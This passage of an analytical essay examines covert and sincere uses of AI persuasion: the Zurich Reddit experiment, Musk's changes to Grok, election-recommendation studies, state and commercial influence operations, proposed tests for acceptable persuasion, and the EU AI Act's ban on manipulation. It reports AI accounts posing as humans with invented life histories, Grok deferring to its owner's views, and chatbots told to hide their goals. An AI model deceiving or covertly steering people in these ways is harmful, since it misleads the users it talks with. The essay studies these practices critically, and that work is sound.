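The researchers had told the models to set ethical concerns aside. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity for the writer, such as a profession or a history of abuse. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI doesn't have. Linch argues that the lying makes the experiment a better guide to misuse, because people who misuse AI will lie too. However, the lying also makes the experiment a poor guide to what honest AI persuasion would achieve on the same forum.

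Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but said the subject was so important to society that the study was crucial "even if it meant disobeying the rules". A university ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher had read every comment before it was posted. They also said that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible. Others have found ways round that problem. OpenAI had already tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, and Velez and colleagues later tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed to be in a study.

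The experiment came to light because the researchers told the moderators about it in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told users in April. According to the draft, no user said during the four months that they suspected an AI was writing the comments. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced "formal legal demands", as 404 Media reported. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks small, but Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the team then decided not to publish.

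The researchers had the AI argue against whatever each person believed, so they weren't spreading their own values. They believed in the research, and they ended their draft by urging platforms to build defences against this kind of manipulation. A striking result would also have helped their careers. The case shows that well-meaning people with a committee's approval will use AI to deceive strangers, but it doesn't show that they would do so to spread their own values.

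### Musk and Grok

Elon Musk fits the temptation claim more closely, because he has strong political views and owns the company that makes Grok. He and xAI, now part of his company SpaceX, say that Grok aims to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". In June 2025 Musk said he would use Grok to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, correct its errors, and retrain Grok on the result. He has also complained that Grok is too "woke" and repeats what established news outlets say.

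xAI acted on these complaints partly through the system prompt. Fortune (2025) describes a July 2025 version that told Grok to treat viewpoints from the media as biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. The New York Times then measured what such changes did. Its reporters ran Grok with its past prompts on 41 political questions from a University of Chicago research centre, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, as FlowingData (2025) quotes the results, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

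Some changes to Grok directly followed Musk's complaints, and xAI reversed some changes after Grok made offensive statements. Musk could therefore shift Grok's politics, but not precisely.

The same month, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it was an xAI product and looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis". If this explanation is right, a model can promote its owner's opinions even if nobody instructs it to.

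The latest evidence comes from October 2026. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 midterm races. It put the question three times per race and told the models not to hedge. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the full counts:

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
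| Answers naming a Republican or Democrat | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Favoured party's share of those | 92% Republican | 97% Democratic |
| Favoured party's share of all answers | 66% | 75% |

Headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) used the larger figures, which leave out refusals. Still, the models were not just following local opinion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

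Grok's choices seem to depend on what it finds online. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers, and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action appeared in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 out of 30 cases. It adds that the researchers noticed some requests to Grok included extra instructions that they could not see. Nobody outside the company knows what those instructions contain, and the company did not answer reporters in time.

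GPT favoured one party at least as strongly as Grok did, but there is no comparable evidence that OpenAI wanted it to. A model's slant is therefore weak evidence of what its owner intended. The case that Musk has deliberately shifted Grok is based on the changed prompts and his own statements, which are much better evidence than a count of recommendations.

Musk may well be sincere. Someone who believes that the internet and the press lean left will see a push to the right as correcting an error, much as the foundation director thinks her assistant corrects parents' mistakes about hitting. He also seems to believe that AI persuasion will work. In an October 2026 post that Tadepalli reproduces, Musk predicted that many people would fall for "super persuasive super intelligences", perhaps including himself. But he has spent heavily on Republican campaigns, and a chatbot with different politics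 from its rivals may attract customers. His convictions, political interests and commercial interests all favour the same changes, so we can't tell from the changes which mattered most.

### Governments that set a model's values or buy influence

Since August 2023, China has openly required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party promotes, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The rules also forbid these services to produce content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system. The government justifies the rules on grounds of national security and the public interest.

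The rule often leads Chinese chatbots to avoid a subject, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, rather than argue for a view of it. But a person who hears only the official account of many subjects ends up in the same position as the woman whose chatbot left out three findings about the sugar tax, and has less chance of hearing the other side elsewhere. Officials may sincerely think that being governed by the Party is good for China, but the rule also protects their power, so they would have a reason to adopt it even without that belief.

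China's covert efforts are harder to document. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described a large set of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that gathers social media data, builds psychological profiles, and uses AI to write tailored posts for fake accounts that behave like people. They mention work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, and profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such operations. The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to provide this service, but much weaker evidence of what it did. A company that wants government contracts has a reason to exaggerate what it can do, and profiling a politician is not in itself an attempt to persuade anyone.

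A New York Times investigation in September 2026 found that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used open-source AI agents to operate thousands of fake social media accounts (The Jerusalem Post, *NYT*). The agents created accounts, posted and coordinated with little human input (*AI agents created thousands of fake accounts*, 2026). This is little evidence of persuasion, since such accounts have usually struggled to find an audience.

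A government can also influence an assistant it doesn't own. *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026), by the small outlet YAC News, draws on filings with the US Justice Department. Israel hired a firm run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, for work that included shaping what chatbots say about Gaza. Israel also paid another company to run a think tank, which published 124 largely AI-written reports in nine days. Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT have all cited the material.

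This avoids having to find an audience, because people who ask an assistant about Gaza already want to hear about it. It also hides the source better than an advert does, because users get the claim from an assistant they chose. It is not known how often the material changed an answer or a reader's mind. Israel presumably saw the work as part of a war for public opinion, in which its officials could be both sincere and self-interested. The contract became public because American law requires those who work for foreign governments to register and file details. The same work for a domestic company or campaign would not have required this.

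In July 2025 Trump used the United States government's power as a customer, ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". His order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI, and it cited an image generator that had changed the race of America's founders. This referred to Google's Gemini, which drew historical figures with the wrong race in 2024, leading Google to apologise. The errors occurred because Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, reflecting a value that many of its staff presumably held.

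The order appears to restrain persuasion, since it tells suppliers not to deliberately build partisan judgements into their models, but it lets the government decide what counts as neutral. It covers only what agencies buy, though a company might find it easier to change a model for everyone than to maintain two versions. Democrats feared that the order would tilt AI to the right, according to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a Washington Post investigation (Schaul, 2026). Schaul's own tests, eleven months after the order, found no general tilt to the right.

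### Fake accounts that took Nvidia's side

Nvidia sells most of the chips that train advanced AI, and export controls limit what it can sell to China. In November 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors the AI industry, reported on more than 400 apparently fake accounts that had taken Nvidia's side for a year. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes thousands of posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit by accounts that posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a data scientist. The accounts argued against export controls, defended Nvidia's chief executive, and played down warnings about AI. Dozens of them replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who wants stricter controls.

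The investigation traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The accounts also promoted the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, which the United States has accused of genocide. It is hard to think of a conviction that would lead someone to support both causes, so the operators were probably working for whoever paid. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had failed to find their source. Nobody has shown who paid for the posts about chips, so the findings aren't evidence that Nvidia did.

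No one has shown that AI wrote the posts, either. Tadepalli thinks they sound like a chatbot, but a person could have written the insults that Model Republic quotes, such as "Peabrains". One account posted the same accusation three times in eight minutes. Tadepalli doubts that anyone changed their mind after reading a reply from an unknown account, and the sceptics' argument about trust supports his view.

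Paid people still do much of this work. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reports that over 80 influencers on X had probably received money to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including defences of chip sales. Unlike new fake accounts, influencers already have followers who trust them. If groups with ample money and easy access to AI still pay people to persuade, the second premise of the temptation claim, that AI is cheap compared with the alternatives, may be weaker than it looks, because the cost of gaining an audience also counts.

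### Companies that promise balance

The large AI companies could promote their political views to hundreds of millions of people, but most say they don't want to. Google says Gemini should not "favor any political ideology". Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally and tests for bias before each release. OpenAI says ChatGPT is objective by default and should not lean in any direction.

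The Washington Post tested six models in June 2026 with questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had designed. Each model had 30 words to answer, and a reporter judged whether it gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Schorr (2026), in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, lists the results:

| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
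|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model for ChatGPT | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Schorr calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced. Gemini usually gave both sides, while Grok gave only one side in 73% of its answers but varied which side it gave. Someone who asked Grok a single question was therefore more likely to get a one-sided answer than someone who asked Claude, even though Grok's answers were more balanced overall.

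The test had only about 30 questions, so each answer changes the result by about three percentage points. Thirty words leave little room for a second position, and a model might give both sides in a longer answer. On some questions the evidence may also favour one side, and a model that reported it accurately would look biased. Still, Gemini gave both sides under the same conditions, so the format alone doesn't explain ChatGPT's result.

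Gab is the most informative case about motive. It is a social network popular with the far right and markets its AI as conservative, yet half of its model's answers gave only a left-leaning position, which Gab can't have wanted. The models probably lean left largely because of the text they learn from and the people who rate their answers, so ChatGPT's slant could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI choosing it. But staff who share a slant may be slower to notice it or to spend money on removing it. This is a weaker form of temptation, in which people with sincere views leave an accidental slant alone because it suits them, rather than pushing their views on anyone. We can't tell from the test whether this happened.

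AI companies' restraint is easier to see when someone asks for a recommendation. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the question that Convovo had put to the underlying models. OpenAI's spokesperson said most people use the apps, so the study did not reflect their experience. Parikh later got the apps to recommend candidates by simply rephrasing the question, and their choices largely matched the models' earlier ones, so the refusals hide a preference without removing it. Parikh expects the preference to show in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Anthropic's Claude recommended a candidate to the Los Angeles voter who asked it.

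A company that refuses still gives up influence it could easily have had and annoys some users. Fear of scandal could explain the refusal as well as principle could. A company that expects politicians of both parties to regulate it has a commercial reason to avoid offending either.

### How much of this is conviction

The cases differ both in their likely motives and in how well the evidence supports them.

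| Case | Likely motive | Evidence that someone used AI this way | Evidence about motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich researchers | Conviction about their research | Strong: their draft and the comments | Good: their own defence |
| Changes to Grok | Conviction, politics and profit | Strong: prompts and tests | Fair: Musk's complaints |
| China's rule | State security and conviction | Strong: a published rule | Weak: each motive predicts it |
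| US order | Conviction and party politics | None: it sets terms for purchases | Fair: the order's own reasons |
| Israel's contract | State security | Fair: legal filings | Fair: the work was for a government at war |
| GoLaxy | Profit and state security | Weak: company documents | Fair: it sought state clients |
| Nvidia-related accounts | Probably profit | Weak: AI may not have written the posts | Weak: nobody knows the client |

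Conviction probably plays a part in several of these cases, including the three with the best evidence of use. This supports the modest version of the temptation claim, that sincere people use such tools and describe it as a public service, but not the stronger version, that sincerity drives most of the use. The Zurich team weren't promoting a creed, Musk and the Chinese government have other reasons too, and the networks of fake accounts mostly look like the work of states and contractors.

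Nobody has documented a case like the foundation director's, in which a charity, church or movement secretly steers people through an assistant for their own good. Such groups may have held back, lacked the means, or done it undetected.

Most of these cases became public for reasons that had little to do with whether the persuasion worked. The Zurich researchers disclosed their experiment. xAI publishes many of its prompts, and Musk complains about Grok in public. China and the United States announced their rules, Israel's contractors had to file public documents, and the Nvidia-related accounts posted repetitive messages. A careful operator with a private model would have left none of this evidence.

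Known cases may make AI persuasion look clumsier than it is, because careless groups are probably easier to catch. Suppose ten groups use it carelessly and ten carefully, and investigators find 80% of the careless groups and 10% of the careful ones. The public record would then contain eight careless groups and one careful one, and a reader would conclude that AI persuasion is mostly clumsy, though half the groups were careful. Tadepalli's impression that bot accounts on social media persuade nobody has the same weakness, because he can only judge the accounts he recognises as bots.

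It is less clear whether the record overcounts or undercounts sincere actors. Sincere people may be more willing to explain themselves, as Musk and the Zurich team did, which would make them look more common than they are. But staff who believe in a cause are less likely to leak, so some sincere efforts may stay hidden. Stated reasons are also a poor guide to motive, since a greedy actor who gets caught will claim to have meant well.

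The missing cases may matter less than we would expect from their number. Velez and colleagues conclude from their eight-week experiment that an AI company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. Slanted answers to questions that people ask anyway may be an exception.

The Reddit experiment is the closest thing to a known case of successful covert use. The forum's users did not uncover it. The researchers told the moderators, as they had planned from the start, because they worked at a university and hoped to publish. A campaign group running the same accounts would have had no reason to disclose them.

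## Which kinds of persuasion a limit should rule out

Some people object to the Zurich experiment on Reddit because its AI accounts invented life histories, others because the accounts hid their purpose or because the people they argued with had not agreed to take part. If only the lying was wrong, it would have been acceptable for an honest AI to argue with the same people in secret. If the secrecy was wrong too, a limit on AI persuasion has to cover a lot more than lies. The limit also has to let doctors, teachers and campaigners keep trying to change people's minds.

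At least six tests could separate acceptable persuasion from unacceptable persuasion. They concern the persuader's methods, its openness, whether the person being persuaded approves, fairness between opponents, how few actors supply the arguments, and whether people can still change their minds afterwards.

### Forbidding manipulative methods

The most familiar test allows rational persuasion and forbids manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, worked out in 2024 what this might mean for AI. They distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what a person comes to believe or do, from process harm, which comes from how the AI persuaded them. In their view, manipulation always does process harm because it weakens people's ability to decide for themselves. Rational persuasion does no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, good arguments might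 convince someone to cook a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

They group the ways an AI can persuade into six mechanisms and rank these by their risk of process harm:

| Risk | Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, claiming false expertise |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, making people doubt their own grip on reality |
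| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, agreeing with whatever the user thinks |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism, or seeming human | A human name, simulated emotion |
| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | Defaults, cherry-picking |
| Lower | Personalisation | Adapting to a user's views and preferences |

The best defence of this test is that people agree more about methods than about outcomes. An AI that persuades people to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already too thin, but it is much less controversial that the AI shouldn't frighten or deceive either of them. A developer can also look for threats in a transcript without waiting to see what happens to the user.

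The hardest case is persuasion that uses many true but selected facts. El-Sayed and colleagues put cherry-picking at the same level of risk as politeness, and they admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice. When Akbulut and colleagues later measured manipulation, they had an AI look for eight cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. Selective use of facts wasn't one of them, even though supplying facts is often the most effective technique in political conversations. Their test would have found no manipulation in a chatbot that gave voters 25 accurate claims for one side and none for the other.

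A ban on those eight cues might also do little to reduce political influence. In the conversations about public policy, telling Gemini 3 Pro to manipulate people raised the share of its replies with at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. In the conversations about investments and food supplements, the same instruction led the model to change some views more often. Manipulation is still unacceptable when it doesn't work, just as a threat is wrong even if it fails, but forbidding it would probably protect investors better than voters.

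Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that choosing among true facts can itself be manipulation. In his example, Anna, who is pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She leaves out some facts about fetal development that would make him doubt her position, because she thinks he would be mistaken to doubt it. Everything she tells him is true and she believes her conclusion, but she has made part of his decision for him without his knowledge. He can't fix this by thinking harder, because he is reasoning from the evidence she picked.

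Breakey doesn't think people have to mention everything. Time is limited, and people know that barristers, politicians and salespeople give only one side. But lack of time is a weak excuse in a long conversation, and weaker still for an AI that can write 300 words almost instantly. So whether leaving something out wrongs someone depends mostly on what that person had reason to expect.

### Whether it would survive openness

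Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which rational manipulation fails because it can't work if the other person understands and consents to it. For AI, the equivalent test is whether the persuasion would still work if people knew who was behind it and what it was meant to achieve. This test is attractive because no official has to decide which facts are relevant. Once people know that a chatbot is designed to make them support a tax, they can look for the other side themselves.

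Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran an experiment close to this. They had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it on behalf of "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants saw one of three things:

- With no disclosure, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.
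- With a prominent label telling people that they were talking to an AI, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and an order to hide its goal, it rose by 6.3 points.

The label probably made no difference because people had already guessed that they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of every group, including the people who saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to one. Learning the chatbot's purpose roughly halved the effect.

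A fair persuader could also lose some influence by being open, so this result doesn't show that half of the effect was manipulation. People who learn that someone is trying to persuade them may discount good arguments along with bad ones, and learning that the chatbot had orders to conceal its goal is a separate reason to distrust it. If patients took a doctor's advice less often once they knew she wanted them to stop drinking, that wouldn't show her advice was manipulative. A better test is whether the actor would still be willing to go ahead if people knew its goal, and would leave them free to walk away.

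Participants couldn't leave the chat until they had exchanged two rounds of messages. In a real campaign, some people would read the disclosure card and close the chat, so disclosure might reduce the campaign's influence by more than half. But it might do less over time, as people get used to the cards and stop reading them. Any reduction also depends on the operator disclosing its real instructions.

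A rule requiring openness does least to limit persuaders who have nothing to hide. A government that broadcasts one view all day under its own name would easily comply, and knowing who is behind the broadcasts is little help to people who have no other source of information.

### Whether the person would approve

Another test is whether the person would approve of the persuasion if they were well informed and had time to think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar idea when it describes rational persuasion as leaving people to "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (Brown, 2024) reports a proposal that health agencies may persuade people if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which the agencies can check by considering whether well-informed people would agree with the justification. This test is appealing because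 it uses people's own standards. A smoker who wants to quit, for example, may welcome daily nagging that other people would find intolerable.

But people can be grateful for a lie. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that half of smokers his age die within five years. He quits, later learns that the figure was invented, and is still glad he heard it. By this test the lie was acceptable, and any operator who expected people to be grateful for it could tell it to millions.

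Persuasion can also produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Someone tricked into joining a religion may later be grateful for the trick. Bostrom and Shulman raise a version of this problem for digital minds, which could be designed to consent to their own misery. Approval is therefore a much better justification if it comes before the persuasion, or from someone who has also heard the other side.

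In practice the persuader usually has to guess what people would approve of, and a sincere one will tend to guess in its own favour. *Paternalistic persuasion* summarises the philosopher George Tsai's view that even giving someone reasons can be paternalistic. This happens if the persuader acts from concern and distrust, implies that the other person can't reason well enough, and gets in the way of their reasoning independently. The foundation director could give parents only sound arguments and still treat them paternalistically.

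### Whether opponents could do the same

An actor could instead consider whether it would accept the same rule for its opponents. This test doesn't require agreement about what is true, and it gives an overconfident actor a reason for restraint that it can understand. For example, a party that would be outraged to find its rival steering voters through a homework assistant has a reason not to do the same.

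The result of this test depends on how the rule is described. A health agency with an anti-smoking chatbot wouldn't want tobacco companies to run a pro-smoking one, so the agency fails if the rule is that anyone may use a chatbot to influence whether people smoke. It passes if the rule is that anyone may openly report accurate evidence about smoking, because that rule would do little to help tobacco companies. Actors will choose the description that suits them, so it helps to keep the desired conclusion out of the rule and to use only conditions that an opponent could check, such as whether the operator has published its instructions.

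Even a well-described rule can be unfair if one side has a much larger audience than the other. A company with 500 million users loses almost nothing by letting a small charity slant its own chatbot. To avoid this unfairness, the company would have to ask whether it would still accept the rule if the two swapped audiences.

### Who supplies the arguments

All of these tests can be applied to one persuader at a time, but *Sophistry on Steroids?*, by the philosopher Robin McKenna, describes a harm that might not show up in any single conversation. McKenna assumes a favourable case, in which AI gives people real arguments and evidence for conclusions that its owners want them to accept. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a good argument has done nothing irrational.

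The harm is to what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". Nobody can think of every argument on every subject, so people depend on friends, newspapers, universities and think tanks for arguments. This works well if the supply is a fair sample of the arguments on each side. Producing arguments used to take time and labour, which limited how much any one group could contribute. AI removes that limit, and only a handful of companies can build the leading models. A few actors could therefore determine the balance of arguments on any issue, even if they meant well. McKenna compares AI to the sophists of ancient Greece, whom people remember for arguing any side for a fee, and thinks AI companies could create huge numbers of them.

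The argument doesn't depend on AI being more persuasive than people, which McKenna doubted it would ever be by much. AI's arguments have to reach people, though, and a million unread essays don't change the balance. Many actors can also run a model they couldn't have built. I think the argument is more convincing if it is about audiences. If most people put their questions to the same two or three assistants, the companies behind those assistants have the power McKenna describes, however many other models exist.

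The hard case for a limit on concentration is a company that has done nothing wrong. Suppose its assistant is accurate and open about its aims, and most of a country uses it because it is the best. The test still counts against it because it supplies most of the arguments people hear. Telling it to be balanced doesn't solve the problem, because a fair sample of the arguments about whether vaccines cause infertility is not half for and half against. McKenna concedes that opponents will disagree about what a fair sample looks like. Several independent companies would help, but they would help less if their models learn from similar text and lean the same way. Most of the models in the Washington Post's test leaned the same way.

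### Whether people can change their minds again

The last test is whether people can still hear dissent and act on it. The best argument for this test is that every persuader is sometimes wrong, and mistakes do much less damage if people can correct them.

Bostrom and Shulman apply this to technology well beyond today's chatbots. They imagine AI that can easily persuade humans, brain technology that can adjust people's motives, and digital minds that others can reprogram. They expect some uses to benefit people, such as breaking an addiction or keeping a promise. But they worry that the technology could change people in ways they would no longer want to reverse. They also worry that employers, religious authorities and political movements might press people into extreme loyalty, and that rival groups could respond with ever stronger commitments.

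They tentatively suggest several safeguards:

- stricter standards for informed consent, and restrictions on some kinds of mental change;
- an initial restriction on deploying extreme persuasive abilities, until people have more precise defences;
- "guardian AIs" or special interfaces between people and highly persuasive systems;
- for digital minds, saved earlier versions that could observe the effects of a change and veto it.

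The restriction on deployment applies most directly to AI companies, but Bostrom and Shulman don't specify how persuasive a system must be to count as extreme. They probably didn't mean an AI that beats champion debaters by four points in a text chat.

A limit that ruled out only lasting changes in belief would allow nearly any single conversation with today's AI, since most of the effect on political opinions is gone within ten months. It might not allow an assistant that makes the same case every week, because the assistant could renew the effect before it faded. The consequences of an action can also last longer than the belief that led to it. A man who joins the army after talking to a chatbot may change his mind within a month and still have years left to serve. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies manipulation in AI conversations, lists the reversibility of the action,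 the user's vulnerability and differences in power among the conditions that can make an otherwise acceptable nudge wrong.

### Three cases

The tests give different results for different persuaders. Suppose that all three of the following use only accurate statements:

- **A public anti-smoking chatbot.** A health agency runs it under its own name and tells users that it wants smokers to quit. It dwells on the harms of smoking, sometimes in frightening terms.
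- **An AI company's assistant.** When users ask about AI regulation, it gives the company's arguments first and at greater length. The company doesn't tell them.
- **A government assistant that defends a war.** The government runs it openly. It describes enemy attacks in detail and passes over civilian deaths caused by its own side. The government blocks foreign assistants and punishes critics of the war.

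| Test | Anti-smoking chatbot | Company's assistant | Government's war assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Doubtful if it relies on fear | Doubtful: selected facts | Doubtful: selected facts |
| Openness | Passes | Fails | Passes on source and aim, not on what it omits |
| Endorsement | Passes for smokers who want to quit | Probably fails: users wanted advice, not lobbying | Unclear while people can't hear the other side |
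| Symmetry | Passes if the rule is open, accurate health advice | Fails if the company would object to a rival doing it | Fails: critics may not answer |
| Concentration | Passes: people have many other sources | Fails if the assistant is dominant | Fails |
| Reversibility | Passes | Mixed: opinions can change, but laws may be slow to follow | Fails: dissent is dangerous and deaths are permanent |

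The anti-smoking chatbot does best, but its methods matter. Brown describes a hypothetical leaflet that asks smokers to imagine their families watching them struggle to breathe, shows pictures of diseased lungs, and lists what the health service could otherwise pay for, such as school meals. These are reasons to quit, but a reader could come to believe that the savings would go to school meals, or to fear smoking more than the risk warrants. Brown accepts that strong emotions sometimes make people's beliefs more accurate, but she objects that such material looks like information when its purpose is to get people to quit. The agency could mostly address this objection by giving the risks in numbers and answering questions about the benefits people get from smoking.

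The company's assistant shows why a ban on manipulative methods isn't enough. A reviewer who read one of its answers might find nothing false or pressuring in it. Breakey mentions a car buyer who expects a best friend who sells cars to be franker than other salespeople. Many users probably see an assistant more as that friend than as an ordinary salesperson. If the company told them that it opposed a bill and had instructed the assistant to favour its view, they could at least treat the answer as advocacy.

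The war assistant would do just as badly if the country were defending itself against an invasion. Its results show that citizens would have trouble finding out if the war were unjust, not that it is. Bostrom and Shulman warn that peace between countries might become harder to keep if governments could reliably prevent their people from revolting against war policies. Most of the assistant's failures come from silencing everyone else. The government could stop doing that and still make its case, which weakens the objection that a country fighting for survival can't observe such limits.

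### What a sincere actor could still get wrong

A sincere actor could pass the tests of method, openness, endorsement and symmetry and still do harm, because none of them can establish that the persuader is right. For example, the health officials who advised against masks in February 2020 could have passed all four with an open and honest chatbot.

Limits on concentration and irreversibility can't establish that either, but they reduce how many people share a mistake and how long it lasts. They also don't rely on actors to judge themselves, which even sincere actors tend to do badly. They don't help against a small persuader who does serious harm quickly, such as a clinic whose chatbot convinces one patient to give up chemotherapy.

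This suggests applying different tests to different actors. Rules against deception and hidden aims make sense for everyone, while concentration and reversibility matter mainly for actors with very large audiences. Endorsement and symmetry work better as questions actors ask themselves than as rules, because so much depends on how they answer.

McKenna doubts that any set of conditions would end political disputes over persuasive AI. If a health service uses it to promote a new vaccine, people who distrust the vaccine will deny that the conditions are met, and may campaign against the technology as well. This is a serious problem for any rule that depends on whether a conclusion is true or an intention is good, but less so for a disclosure rule, because both sides could in principle check whether the health service had published the chatbot's instructions.

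### The free-speech objection

Burtell and Woodside begin their paper by quoting the American judge Antonin Scalia, who summed up democracy as "Persuade your fellow citizens it's a good idea and pass a law." On this view, a limit should rule out only deception. If a speaker tells the truth, listeners can weigh it for themselves, and opponents can supply whatever is missing. A stricter limit would need an official to decide which true statements are misleading, how much emotion is too much, or what a fair balance of arguments would be.

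The people most eager to make those decisions may be the ones the limit was meant to restrain. The government in the third case would welcome a law against manipulative chatbots if it could use the law against peace campaigners. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is wrong, but he still worries about states that try to police it. A system for suppressing falsehoods can expand to suppress true statements that might mislead people, and then true statements that are politically unwelcome. He thinks Twitter arguably did some of this during the pandemic. By his account, it secretly suppressed accurate concerns about vaccines and government policy at the request of American agencies. Limits can also shift power, and Burtell and Woodside point out that if companies lose access to some kinds of persuasive AI, states and criminals may gain by comparison.

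This is a very strong objection to punishing people for selecting facts, which every campaigner does. It is a weaker objection to disclosure, because the speaker can go on making the same arguments and the listener knows more. Disclosure could endanger dissidents who may need to stay anonymous to stay out of prison, but it might not have to identify them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions halved its effect, even though people knew the sponsor only as a campaign.

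The objection also depends on opponents being able to answer, which is doubtful if one company or government controls the assistant that most people use. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that freedom of speech may need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. They are discussing the rights of AIs, but the comparison applies at least as well to whoever owns one. A limit on how much of a country's audience one persuader may control wouldn't require anyone to judge what the persuader said. A government could still abuse it, for instance by setting the limit just below its largest critic's share, but a court can check a number more easily than decide whether a true statement is misleading.

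## Laws, company rules and technical measures that exist or are proposed

Most existing rules on AI persuasion ban certain methods or require some disclosure. An actor that believes in its cause and also controls the AI is the hardest for these rules to restrain. A rule can restrain such an actor only if its definition of wrongdoing covers that actor and outsiders can notice a breach.

### The European ban on manipulation

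Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann notes in *Prohibited AI practices* (2025). A practice is illegal only if it meets four conditions at once. The European Commission explained them in non-binding guidelines that month:

- **Supply or use.** Someone must put the AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. This covers both the developer and an organisation that uses the developer's system. Free open-source systems get no exemption.
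- **Technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Nobody has to have intended this, since a model can learn to manipulate from its training data. False statements that a model makes by accident normally don't count if the developer has warned users and taken precautions.
- **Distortion.** The technique must have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
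- **Harm.** The decision must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and later changes added manipulation, deception, harm to groups and unintended effects.

Much of what experiments have measured still falls outside the condition about distortion. A ten-point change in someone's opinion may not lead to any decision. Authorities would also normally ask how a technique affects an average member of the group it targets, and an assistant that changes one vote in fifty barely affects the average user, though it could decide an election. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but each individual must also be significantly affected, so small effects on millions of people can't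 be added together to meet that requirement.

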